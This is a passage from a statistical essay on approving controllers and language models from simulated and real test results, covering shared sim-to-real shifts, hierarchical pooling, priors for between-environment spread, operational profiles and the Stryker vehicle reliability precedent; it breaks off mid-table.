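Suppose a controller succeeds in 990 of 1,000 runs in each of ten simulators, but its real reliability is 93%, below the required 95%. On the log-odds scale, 99% is 4.60 and 93% is 2.59, so δ is 2.0. With the priors used earlier for the full model, the 95% interval for the simulators' typical reliability is about 98.8% to 99.2%. Ten times as many runs with the same success rate would narrow it to between 98.9% and 99.1%. The approval probability for a new environment from the same population is above 0.999, so the approver would accept the controller without any real runs.

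A modest number of real runs may not correct this. Suppose the controller succeeds in 93 of 100 real runs. Those runs alone give an approval probability of 0.13. If the model includes them as an eleventh group, the approval probability is still roughly 0.99, because the ten simulators agree so closely that the model estimates little difference between groups and attributes the seven failures mostly to chance. A direct comparison shows the discrepancy much more clearly, since a controller with 99% reliability would fail seven or more of 100 runs in only about one in 14,000 such tests.

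Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for years, since they have many models and only one Earth. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) separates the differences between climate models from the errors they all share. It argues that shared errors are inevitable because the models rely on the same limited knowledge and face similar technical constraints. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) argues against treating reality as one more draw from the models. It says the usual analysis understates the uncertainty if researchers can name even one bias the models share.

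Both papers add an extra term for the gap between models and reality. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) describes a formal version in which each simulator's output is a shared part plus its own residual, while the truth depends on the shared part plus a separate discrepancy. The simulators are exchangeable with one another, and the truth has the same covariance with each of them. This property, called coexchangeability, does not require the truth to look like another simulator.

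An approver could likewise give δ a normal prior centred on zero. For the ten simulators above, with no real runs, a standard deviation of 0.5 for δ gives an approval probability of about 0.999, while 1 gives 0.95 and 2 gives 0.79. The approval probability therefore depends on a standard deviation that simulation cannot determine. The FDA allows for this kind of bias parameter in drug trials when there is reliable evidence about the size of a bias or reason to suspect one.

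### Shared shifts in robot simulators

Recent robot tests suggest that such shifts are common. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and ran five control systems on both. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was a language-model agent that used one of those policies for grasping. Each system attempted the same 45 table layouts once in simulation and once on the real arm. None had trained on real data from that setup.

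| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 1.10 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.56 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 1.35 |
| π₀.₅ | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 1.49 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 0.56 |

All five systems did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the paired attempts, the system succeeded in simulation and failed on the real arm, while the reverse happened in only 10. The log-odds differences, calculated here from the counts, average about 1.0. Their standard errors are as large as about 0.5, so the results are compatible with the same shift for all five systems. One likely cause, according to Hickok, is that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.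 A heavy simulated bin helps every controller that might bump into it.

The shift of 2.0 in the ten-simulator example is larger than any of these. A shift of 1.0 would turn a 99% success rate in simulation into about 97.3% in reality, which meets a 95% requirement but falls far short of a 99% one. That conversion is uncertain, however, because these systems mostly succeeded in 25% to 75% of their simulated attempts, and a simulator's errors may be quite different for a controller that almost never fails.

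Hickok's simulator ranked the five systems in the same order as the real arm did, which is useful to a developer choosing between them. But adding the same amount to every score changes neither a ranking nor a correlation, so a high correlation between simulated and real scores cannot rule out a shared shift. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, along with slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than in reality. It concludes that this bias doesn't make the simulator less useful for comparing policies. That is reasonable, but an approval depends on the absolute scores. *DreamFAR* (2026), another learned simulator, also gave higher scores than reality, with a correlation of 0.71 across only six combinations of policy and task.

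Even the ranking of policies can differ between simulation and the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five policies that take camera images and natural-language instructions as input. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best. In a further test, though, replacing a banana with other objects in simulation changed the policies' success rates but not their order.

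Training a policy in a simulator can make the simulator's errors worse, because the policy learns to exploit them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studied simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. Policies trained in several of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Simulators that learn from the same fall-free recording can all predict that a policy is safe because none of them has any data on falling. *Wrong Together* (2026) similarly argues that language models that simulate survey respondents may agree because they share an error.

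Simulation can also understate a controller's real performance. In three real-robot experiments in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the simulated scores were lower than the real ones by between 0.005 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An approver therefore cannot assume that every simulated success rate is an upper bound on the real one, which is how Hickok recommends treating the rates from his own benchmark. The size and direction of the shift have to be estimated from real data.

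### Outliers and clusters

Systematic differences among the tested environments also cause problems, although the test results can at least reveal these differences. Suppose a controller makes 30 runs in each of ten cities. It succeeds every time in the nine dry cities and 28 times in the icy one. The icy city's own runs give an approval probability of 0.20 for a 95% requirement. Pooling all ten cities with the Beta population and the moment method of Example A raises this to about 0.75. The increase comes entirely from the runs on dry roads. If the controller's true reliability on ice were 90%, it would still succeed in at least 28 of 30 runs about 41% of the time.

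Testers have often sampled unusual conditions least, which strengthens the pull towards the other cities. The outlier also affects the other cities' estimates by widening the estimated population distribution, as PPO-1M did in Example A. A population distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve reduces both effects because it allows for an occasional extreme group without widening to fit it.

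Environments that fall into two clusters cause a different error. Suppose five cities have reliabilities of 99% and five have 91%, and extensive testing has established all ten figures. A single bell curve on the log-odds scale has its centre at about 97%, where there are no cities, and a τ of about 1.2. It gives a new city a 66% chance of meeting a 95% requirement, whichever cluster the city belongs to. If the new city belongs to the weaker cluster and produces 28 successes in 30 runs, the single-curve model gives an approval probability of about 0.5. A model that included the clusters would put it near zero, because it would estimate the city's reliability at close to 91%.

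When testers know which cluster each group belongs to, they can model the clusters separately or add a level to the hierarchy. With the added level, simulators vary around their cluster's average, and the cluster averages vary around an overall average. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) proposes such a level to allow closely related simulators to have similar errors. It also cites a climate analysis that added one based on the models' development history and got results much like those from treating all the models as exchangeable. The extra level may therefore change little in practice, but it counts the evidence more accurately, because ten simulators built on two physics engines provide only two observations of how engines differ.

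If all ten use the same engine, they provide no information on that question. The shared shift is then an extreme case of clustering, in which testers have sampled one cluster and the controller will work in another.

### Measuring the shift with paired runs

The obvious reply to the shared-shift argument is that testers can measure δ. If they run a controller in a simulator and in reality under matching conditions, the average difference between the results estimates the shift. Badithela and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SureSim, which combines a few real runs with many simulated ones:

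1. Draw *n* + *N* test conditions at random from the real range of conditions, such as objects and starting positions.
2. Build a simulated copy of each one.
3. Run the policy in every simulated copy and record a score *f* between 0 and 1.
4. Choose *n* of the conditions at random, run the policy there on the real robot, and record the real score *Y*.
5. Average the differences *Y* − *f* over these *n* pairs. This average is the rectifier, an estimate of the simulator's bias.
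6. Add the rectifier to the average simulated score over all *n* + *N* conditions.
7. Calculate a confidence interval by a method that is valid for any scores between fixed limits, even with small samples.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ(*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + [1/(*n* + *N*)] Σ*f*ᵢ,

where the first sum covers the pairs and the second covers all the simulated conditions. If the simulated average is 99% and the pairs show that real results are 6 points lower, the estimate is 93%. The simulator's bias cancels on average, however large it is, because *f* enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The method needs no assumption that reality resembles a draw from a population of simulators.

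However, precision still depends on the real runs. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is about Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*, compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the real runs alone. Simulation helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores, which requires the simulated robot to succeed and fail in roughly the same conditions as the real one.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Panda robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software converted a photograph of each object into a 3D model for the simulator. One of the two policies tested had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that they fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores gave partial credit, for example 0.5 for a successful grasp. To make the paired real and simulated results match more closely, the team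 used the same random seed for both and averaged over 20 slightly different simulated starts for each real one. Every analysis used 60 pairs and a 90% confidence level, and was repeated on 100 random selections of the data.

| Experiment | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
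| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. An interval 16 percentage points wide is still of little use to an approver who must distinguish 93% from 99%. More simulation would not have helped much, since the 60 pairs set a lower limit on the width.

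The third experiment is the most relevant to approval because the policy almost always succeeded. The real scores hardly varied, so most of the variation in the paired differences came from the simulator's errors. The variance of the differences was twice that of the real scores. None of the team's methods did better than using the real runs alone.

Highly reliable controllers are difficult for any method of this kind, as a simple calculation shows. The real failure probability is at most the probability of failing in simulation plus the probability of succeeding in simulation but failing in reality. If the simulated reliability is known to be 99%, meeting a 95% requirement with this bound means showing that the second probability is at most 4%. With a uniform prior and a required posterior probability of 0.95, that takes 73 pairs without such a disagreement. Testing the real controller directly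 takes only 58 runs without a failure.

The method also needs the additional simulated conditions to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. Badithela and colleagues could not fully arrange this, so they drew the extra objects from a repository of more than 2,100 digital models and treated the real objects as representative. In the experiment with four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the repository objects. The rectifier cannot correct for a difference between two sets of simulated objects. Putting the published averages into the formula gives about 0.78 for a policy that averaged 0.825 on the real robot. If this is an error, it underestimates the policy's performance, but easier repository objects would have led to an overestimate.

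Methods that use the simulator more aggressively than SureSim can lose their coverage guarantee. One example is control variates, an older technique that estimates from the data how strongly to rely on the simulator. In tests on artificial data with a known answer, control variates sometimes gave narrower intervals than SureSim. But as the amount of simulated data grew, those intervals missed the true mean more often than they should have, while SureSim's kept their stated coverage.

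*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction in a benchmark for fine manipulation, with a simulator that reconstructs its scenes from images of real ones. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) points out that such corrections work best when the simulator is already close to reality, and proposes an alternative. Simulators predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and the strength of the prediction, expressed as a bet, becomes the weight of that real result in the final estimate. An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if its predictions tend to be right. The paper proves that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average only when the weights reduce the variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng,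 2026) combines the betting method with confidence intervals that remain valid whenever testers decide to stop.

All these methods measure performance under the conditions of the real runs. Hickok's real arm stood in one room, with fixed lighting and camera positions. If the controller will work somewhere else, the change of setting is a further shift, and the paired runs contain no information about it.

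## Approval for a tested environment, a mix of environments, or a new one

An approval applies only to stated operating conditions. Suppose testers have run a delivery robot's controller in five cities. The robot's owner may want to use it in one of those cities, in all five, or in an untested sixth. A single fitted model gives an approval probability for each plan, and the three probabilities can differ widely.

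### Three reliabilities from one model

In the full model, the log-odds of success for controller *i* in environment *j* are μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ. The function logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds into a probability.

| Where the controller will work | Reliability | Claim that an approval supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tested environment *j* | *p*ᵢⱼ = logistic(μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ) | The controller meets the requirement in this environment |
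| A known mix of tested environments | *R*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ | The controller meets the requirement on average over all its runs |
| An untested environment | *p*ᵢ′ = logistic(μ + *a*ᵢ + *e*′ + *x*′) | The controller will meet the requirement in the next environment |

The weights *w*ⱼ add up to 1 and form the operational profile, which is how often the operator expects each environment to occur in deployment. The terms *e*′ and *x*′ are new draws from the distributions of environment effects and interactions, which have spreads τₑ and τₓ.

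Software can calculate all three approval probabilities from the same posterior draws. For the untested environment, it must also generate a new *e*′ and *x*′ for each draw. Setting *e*′ and *x*′ to zero instead gives controller *i*'s reliability in a typical environment, logistic(μ + *a*ᵢ), which is easy to mistake for a forecast for the next environment. The interval for this typical reliability keeps narrowing as testers add cities, even though reliability in the next city may be far from it.

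The operational profile has to come from expected use. Dividing total successes by total runs instead weights each environment by how often testers ran it. Suppose a controller succeeds in 99% of runs in each of four dry cities and 85% in an icy one. With equal testing in all five, the average is 96.2%. If 5% of deliveries are in the icy city, the average is 98.3%. If a winter contract raises that share to 40%, the same controller averages 93.4% and no longer meets a 95% requirement.

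### What a good average can hide

The controller comfortably passes on average, at 98.3%, but still fails 15% of its runs on ice. It could even fail every run in an environment that makes up 4% of deployment and still average 95.04%, if it succeeded in 99% of runs elsewhere. In general, an average of *R* puts no lower limit on the reliability of an environment whose weight is less than 1 − *R*, so a controller can pass on average while failing in the rare conditions that worry safety engineers most.

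An average also describes future runs correctly only if each run is a new draw from the mix. The chance of 20 successes in a row is then 0.983²⁰, or 71%. If each robot instead stays in one city, the chance is 82% in a dry city and 4% in the icy one, so the 71% is no use to an operator in the icy city.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's work on evaluation statistics, describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two question sets, one on small tables of data and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models' results were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more from one question to another. Equal averages can therefore come from different patterns of failure, and perhaps only one of those patterns would help the operator identify particular conditions to avoid.

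An approver who cares about every environment can require each one to pass separately, or calculate the probability that all of them meet the standard. That joint probability cannot exceed the lowest individual probability. A less strict option is to estimate how many environments meet the standard. The expected number is the sum of the individual probabilities. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes this kind of count for prompts, such as the number of coding prompts on which a model has more than a required probability of passing a security test. That method gives each prompt an independent prior, so it does no pooling, but an approver can calculate the same count from a pooled model's draws.

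### A city where nobody has tested

For one controller, the two sources of variation between environments combine into a single spread, τ² = τₑ² + τₓ². If its typical log-odds μ + *a*ᵢ and τ were known exactly, the probability that a new environment meets the requirement would be

Φ[(μ + *a*ᵢ − log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)))/τ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

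Suppose the median reliability across environments is exactly 98% and τ is 1. The log-odds are 3.89 for 98% and 2.94 for the 95% requirement, so the probability that a new city meets the requirement is Φ(0.947), or about 83%. More runs in the old cities cannot change this, because the calculation already assumes that the median and the spread are known exactly. For the probability to reach 95%, τ would have to be at most 0.947/1.645, or about 0.58.

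| Spread between environments, τ | New environments that meet 95% if the median is 98% | If the median is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 97% | above 99.9% |
| 1 | 83% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 86% |
| 2 | 68% | 80% |

An operator who plans to expand into several cities is less likely to meet the requirement in all of them than in any one. With a median of 98% and τ = 1, the chance is 83% for one new city and 0.83⁵, or about 39%, for all of five new cities.

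The average over all possible new environments is 96.9% in this example, lower than the median because the bad environments fall further below the median than the good ones rise above it. A company that spreads its robots evenly over hundreds of new cities could reasonably claim to meet 95% on average, even though about 17% of those cities would fall short. NIST's report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalised accuracy, the expected performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy needs wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. It is still an average, so it corresponds to the 96.9% here and does not directly measure performance in the next individual city.

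The practical remedy is to run some tests in the new city. With the same population, 23 runs there without a failure would raise the approval probability from 0.83 to 0.95. Reaching 0.95 under a uniform prior would take 58 such runs. Pooling therefore reduces the number of runs needed by more than half in this case, provided that the new city comes from the same population and testers have the spread right.

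### A few environments say little about τ

Testers never know τ exactly. Suppose they have run the controller so often in five cities that its reliability in each is certain, and these reliabilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale around a centre of 98%. If τ were also 0.5, about two-thirds of such cities would have reliabilities between 96.7% and 98.8%. But a 95% interval for τ, based on the usual chi-squared distribution for a sample variance, runs from 0.30 to 1.44. Nearly every new city would meet a 95% requirement if τ were 0.30, but only about three-quarters would if it were 1.44. With the same observed standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.26 to 3.1 for three cities and from 0.34 to 0.91 for ten.

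The prior for τ then has a large effect. The table below shows the approval probability for a new city in this example, averaged over the posterior for both the centre and τ. The prior for the centre is flat.

| Prior for τ | 3 tested cities | 5 tested cities | 10 tested cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on τ | 0.774 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
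| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) on τ², with ε close to 0 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

Only the last prior leads to approval at a threshold of 0.95, and it exceeds the threshold by the most with the fewest cities. This prior puts almost all its probability on values of τ below 0.2. Three cities provide too little evidence to overturn that assumption, and ten provide somewhat more. The approver would need 16 cities with the same observed spread to approve under the uniform prior, and 11 under the inverse-gamma prior.

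The standard advice on this choice comes from Gelman (2006), *Prior Distributions for Variance Parameters in Hierarchical Models*. He recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are enough groups. With fewer than about five, he warns, that prior can allow implausibly large values, so he recommends the half-t family, the positive half of a bell curve with heavier tails. The half-Cauchy, the heaviest-tailed member in common use, favours moderate spreads but allows a large one if the data support it. The approver still has to choose the prior's scale, and a value of 1 in log-odds is reasonable only if differences of that size are plausible between the environments in question.

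He advises against the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on τ², long used as a supposedly neutral default. On the log τ scale, this prior is nearly flat above √ε and falls quickly below it. When test results are noisy enough to be compatible with no spread, the likelihood stays flat as τ approaches zero, so the data cannot rule out tiny values. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers this cut-off at √ε from about 0.03 to 0.003, so a seemingly vaguer prior gives more weight to near-complete pooling. The prior looks harmless in the table only because the example treats every tested city's reliability as certain, which rules out τ = 0.

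If a controller's typical reliability is above the requirement, overestimating τ makes approval in a new city harder, and underestimating it makes approval too easy. An approver should therefore repeat the calculation with several defensible priors. If the approval decision changes, testing in more cities will do more to settle it than adding runs in the cities already tested.

### Pooling across tasks in HiBayES

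Language model evaluations have the same structure, with kinds of task in place of environments and questions in place of runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's success probability at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). With so much data, pooling hardly moved either estimate from the observed rate.

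The overall score depends on the mix of tasks it is meant to represent. Scoring all the answers together gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the coding and reasoning scores, at about two-thirds. Luettgau and colleagues call the higher figure an overestimate. This is true if coding and reasoning deserve equal weight, but a user whose work is 84% reasoning should expect about 78%. Each figure implies an operational profile, or mix of tasks, that nobody chose by looking at actual use.

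Their prior for τ, the spread between kinds of task, is the half-normal with scale 0.1 from the last row of the table above. It would be a poor basis for predicting a third kind of task, though it does no harm in their example, which estimates only the two kinds they tested. The two scores differ by 1.78 in log-odds, a standard deviation of 1.26, but if we treat them as exact and apply the published priors, τ is only about 0.35. The resulting 95% interval for a third kind of task is roughly 47% to 83%, no wider than the gap between the two scores.

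An approver should also avoid the framework's test for whether two systems perform equally well. Under this test, two systems count as equivalent when the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. With a uniform prior, a controller with five successes in five runs has an interval from 61% to 100%. That contains the interval for a controller with 900 successes in 1,000 runs, so the two would count as equivalent even though the first has only five runs.

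Later work supports the case for modelling the groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of results. On tasks where models act over several steps, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Stability is useful, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) also borrows evidence across benchmark domains, while allowing for differences between them, to calculate an overall score.

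### HIP-LLM and the operational profile

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make the operational profile an explicit part of the model. Their method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It works in three steps:

1. Within each domain, a common Beta distribution with an unknown mean and concentration partially pools the subdomain reliabilities.
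2. The reliability of a domain is the average of its subdomains, weighted by how often users are expected to need each one.
3. The overall reliability is the average of the domains, weighted in the same way. Domains share no evidence with one another.

The method repeats the calculation for a set of priors and reports the range of answers. This matters because the experiments have only two subdomains per domain, which provide very little evidence about how much subdomains vary.

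One experiment changed the weights of two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H, within the reasoning domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so increasing the weight of RACE-H from 10% to 90% lowers Sonnet's average only from about 89% to 85%. GPT-4o's listed scores were 91% and 55%, so the same change lowers its average from about 87% to 59%. GPT-4o's RACE-H score is doubtful because it is far below the 86% listed for Claude Haiku 3.5, yet the paper describes fitted results in which GPT-4o ranks above Haiku on that test. The example still illustrates how much a profile matters when a system's scores are uneven.

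Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known overall reliability of 58.60% and four subdomains, which had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 test results. They compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES and two Beta-binomial models that estimate each subdomain separately, one with uniform priors and one with informative priors. Each method used three sets of weights: dataset sizes, the true profile with errors of up to 20%, and the true profile. The table gives the distance between each method's median estimate and the true reliability, in percentage points.

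| Method | Error with dataset weights | Error with approximate profile | Error with true profile | 90% interval with true profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, uniform priors | 1.27 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| Separate estimates, informative priors | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 55.4% to 60.4% |
| HiBayES | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM, range over its priors | 1.09 to 1.47 | 0.86 to 1.62 | 0.44 to 1.22 | 54.5% to 61.0% |

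Pooling with HiBayES gave slightly less accurate estimates than separate estimation with uniform priors under all three profiles. The informative priors did best, but they were centred on the true reliabilities, which a real assessor would not know. All the errors are well inside the intervals, so the comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods. Using the true profile instead of the dataset sizes reduced the error of the separate estimates by about half a percentage point, more than any switch between methods with single priors achieved under the true profile.

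With ten times as much data, the two separate models and HiBayES agreed to within 0.03 percentage points under each profile. The corresponding HIP-LLM results contain an error. With the true profile, the medians run from 57.84% to 57.97%, but the 90% interval starts at 58.32%. The interval is supposed to run from the lowest 5% point to the highest 95% point of all the posteriors, so it must contain every median. The results for the approximate profile have the same problem, so these figures cannot support a claim that HIP-LLM is more or less accurate with large samples.

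The experiments used dataset sizes as a stand-in for real usage, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say would be inadequate for an actual deployment. Their overall reliability estimate also covers only tested subdomains. An assessor who expects users to bring new kinds of task needs the calculation for an untested environment as well, which gives a wider spread.

### Near-duplicate tests

Environments are hard to count because several of them may be nearly the same. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) study this problem for prompts in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar prompts. All the prompts in a group share one success probability, with no pooling between groups. The number of groups is unknown, so the method averages over plausible values. The overall score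 gives each group equal weight.

One study tested two small language models on four sets of prompts designed to provoke security failures, running each prompt 25 times. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping related prompts reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. On one kind of attack, the plain averages were 31% for one model and 21% for the other, but grouping changed them to about 25% and 24%. Most of the apparent difference had come from repeated variations on a few prompts.

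For that attack, grouping by human-assigned labels instead gave 20% and 23%, which reverses the order of the two models. The order therefore depends on who or what decides which prompts are alike. Weighting each group equally is also a choice of profile, and a common failure may deserve more weight than a rare one.

For a controller, five test routes in one city are closer to one environment than to five. Counting them as five environments makes the observed spread between environments too small and the number of environments too large. Both errors raise the approval probability for a new city.

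### Stopping an evaluation early

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, or once further tests have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine trials with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. Pilditch ran all the planned attempts anyway, and the full and shortened results differed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

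A controller can reach the target interval width and still not qualify for approval, though. If the target width is 5 percentage points, the prior is uniform and the controller succeeds in 95% of its runs, testing in a single environment would stop after roughly 360 runs. The interval would then run from about 92% to 97%, and the approval probability for a 95% requirement would be below 0.5. If the controller never failed, testing would stop after 68 runs. That is enough for a 95% requirement at a threshold of 0.95, but a 99.9% requirement would take 2,994 runs.

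The tool has a safeguard for rare events, which makes it continue for longer when the success rate is below 1%. This suits evaluators who don't want to miss a dangerous ability that a model shows only occasionally. An approver worries about rare failures in a controller that nearly always succeeds, so the safeguard would have to apply when the success rate is near 100%.

Early stopping can also leave whole conditions untested. In the most extreme trial, testing would have ended after 54 attempts, so at least 146 of the 200 questions would have gone untried. Random ordering makes this acceptable for estimating an average over similar questions. But an approver who needs to judge each city, or estimate the spread between cities, has to set a minimum number of runs in every city and a minimum number of cities.

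The intervals may be too narrow. In a simulation with moderate differences between questions, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He also warns that pooling can make coverage worse when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, and any controller worth approving should have a success rate close to 100%.

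## A worked precedent: vehicle variants and test phases

The best-documented case of pooling across both variants and test conditions concerns the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle that the US Army buys in several versions built on one chassis. In 2003 the Army tested these variants in two phases. Developmental tests checked, under fairly controlled conditions, whether the vehicles met their specifications. In the operational tests that followed, typical users drove them for two weeks under realistic conditions. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* (Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) used data from both phases to estimate each variant's reliability in operational use. The study came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

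### Miles between aborts

The Army requires a vehicle to average at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that stop it from entering service or force it out of service at once. If the failure rate is constant, a vehicle that just meets this standard has probability exp(−*d*/1,000) of completing *d* miles without an abort, so the requirement is equivalent to 95% reliability on a mission of about 50 miles.

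| Variant | Developmental miles | Aborts | Miles per abort | Operational miles | Aborts | Miles per abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 61,623 | 39 | 1,580 | 29,982 | 35 | 857 |
| Antitank missile | 30,086 | 17 | 1,770 | 10,334 | 12 | 861 |
| Engineer squad | 25,095 | 35 | 717 | 3,771 | 13 | 290 |
| Mortar carrier | 3,702 | 7 | 529 | 4,521 | 4 | 1,130 |
| Reconnaissance | 23,742 | 11 | 2,158 | 5,374 | 2 | 2,687 |
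| Commander's | 24,160 | 11 | 2,196 | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 |
| Fire support | 24,385 | 11 | 2,217 | 2,306 | 1 | 2,306 |
| Medical evacuation | none | none | none | 1,967 | 0 | none |

Four of the eight variants had two aborts or fewer in the operational phase, mainly because two weeks of driving covers little distance compared with the average distance between failures. A panel of the US National Research Council had studied this problem for the Stryker in 2004. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, a chapter of the panel's report, shows that a vehicle must drive about three times the required average distance between failures, without a failure, to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. A vehicle whose true average is one and a half times the requirement has only a 13.5% chance of driving that far without a failure, and even one at three times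 the requirement has only a 37% chance.

### Separate analyses and complete pooling

The Defense Department's usual method analyses each variant and phase separately with an exponential model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Its estimate is miles driven divided by aborts. For the commander's vehicle, the operational estimate is 8,494 miles per abort, with a 95% interval from 1,525 to 335,495. Dickinson and colleagues doubt this figure because the same vehicle averaged under 2,200 miles in developmental tests and its design had changed little in between.

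The same data give an approval probability. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, *r* aborts in *T* miles, and *x* = *T*/1,000, the probability that the variant meets the requirement is

1 − e⁻ˣ(1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*ʳ/*r*!).

For the medical vehicle, with no aborts in 1,967 miles, this is 1 − e⁻¹·⁹⁶⁷, or 0.86. Only the commander's vehicle would pass at a threshold of 0.95.

Complete pooling of the operational data treats all eight variants as one vehicle with 68 aborts in 66,749 miles. That gives 982 miles per abort, with an interval from 774 to 1,264 and an approval probability of about 0.41. Adding the developmental tests brings the total to 199 aborts in 259,542 miles, or one per 1,304 miles, and raises the approval probability above 0.999. The Army would then accept the engineer squad vehicle along with the others, although it broke down every 290 miles in operational use.

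### The hierarchical model

Dickinson and colleagues let the variants differ and allowed for a change between phases. In their model, the distance *t* that a vehicle of variant *j* drives before an abort follows

*t* ~ Weibull(ηⱼ, β) in developmental tests

*t* ~ Weibull(δηⱼ, β) in operational tests

ηⱼ ~ Gamma(*a*, *b*).

Under the Weibull distribution, the probability of driving *t* miles without an abort is exp[−(*t*/η)ᵝ]. A larger η means longer distances. The shape β determines whether the failure rate rises or falls with distance, and β = 1 gives the exponential model. The third line partially pools the variants by drawing their values of η from one population. The factor δ multiplies every variant's typical distance when testing moves from the developmental to the operational phase.

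This structure deals with the shared shift that a set of simulators cannot reveal. Seven variants ran in both phases, so the data contain direct evidence about δ. The estimate was 0.83, a 17% drop, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.26.

The table compares the results for operational use. The separate intervals come from the exponential model and the hierarchical ones from the Weibull model, so they differ in model as well as in pooling. The hierarchical approval probabilities are approximations from the published intervals, assuming each posterior is roughly normal on a log scale.

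| Variant | Separate 95% interval, miles | Approval probability | Hierarchical estimate and 95% interval, miles | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 616 to 1,230 | 0.16 | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) | 0.90 |
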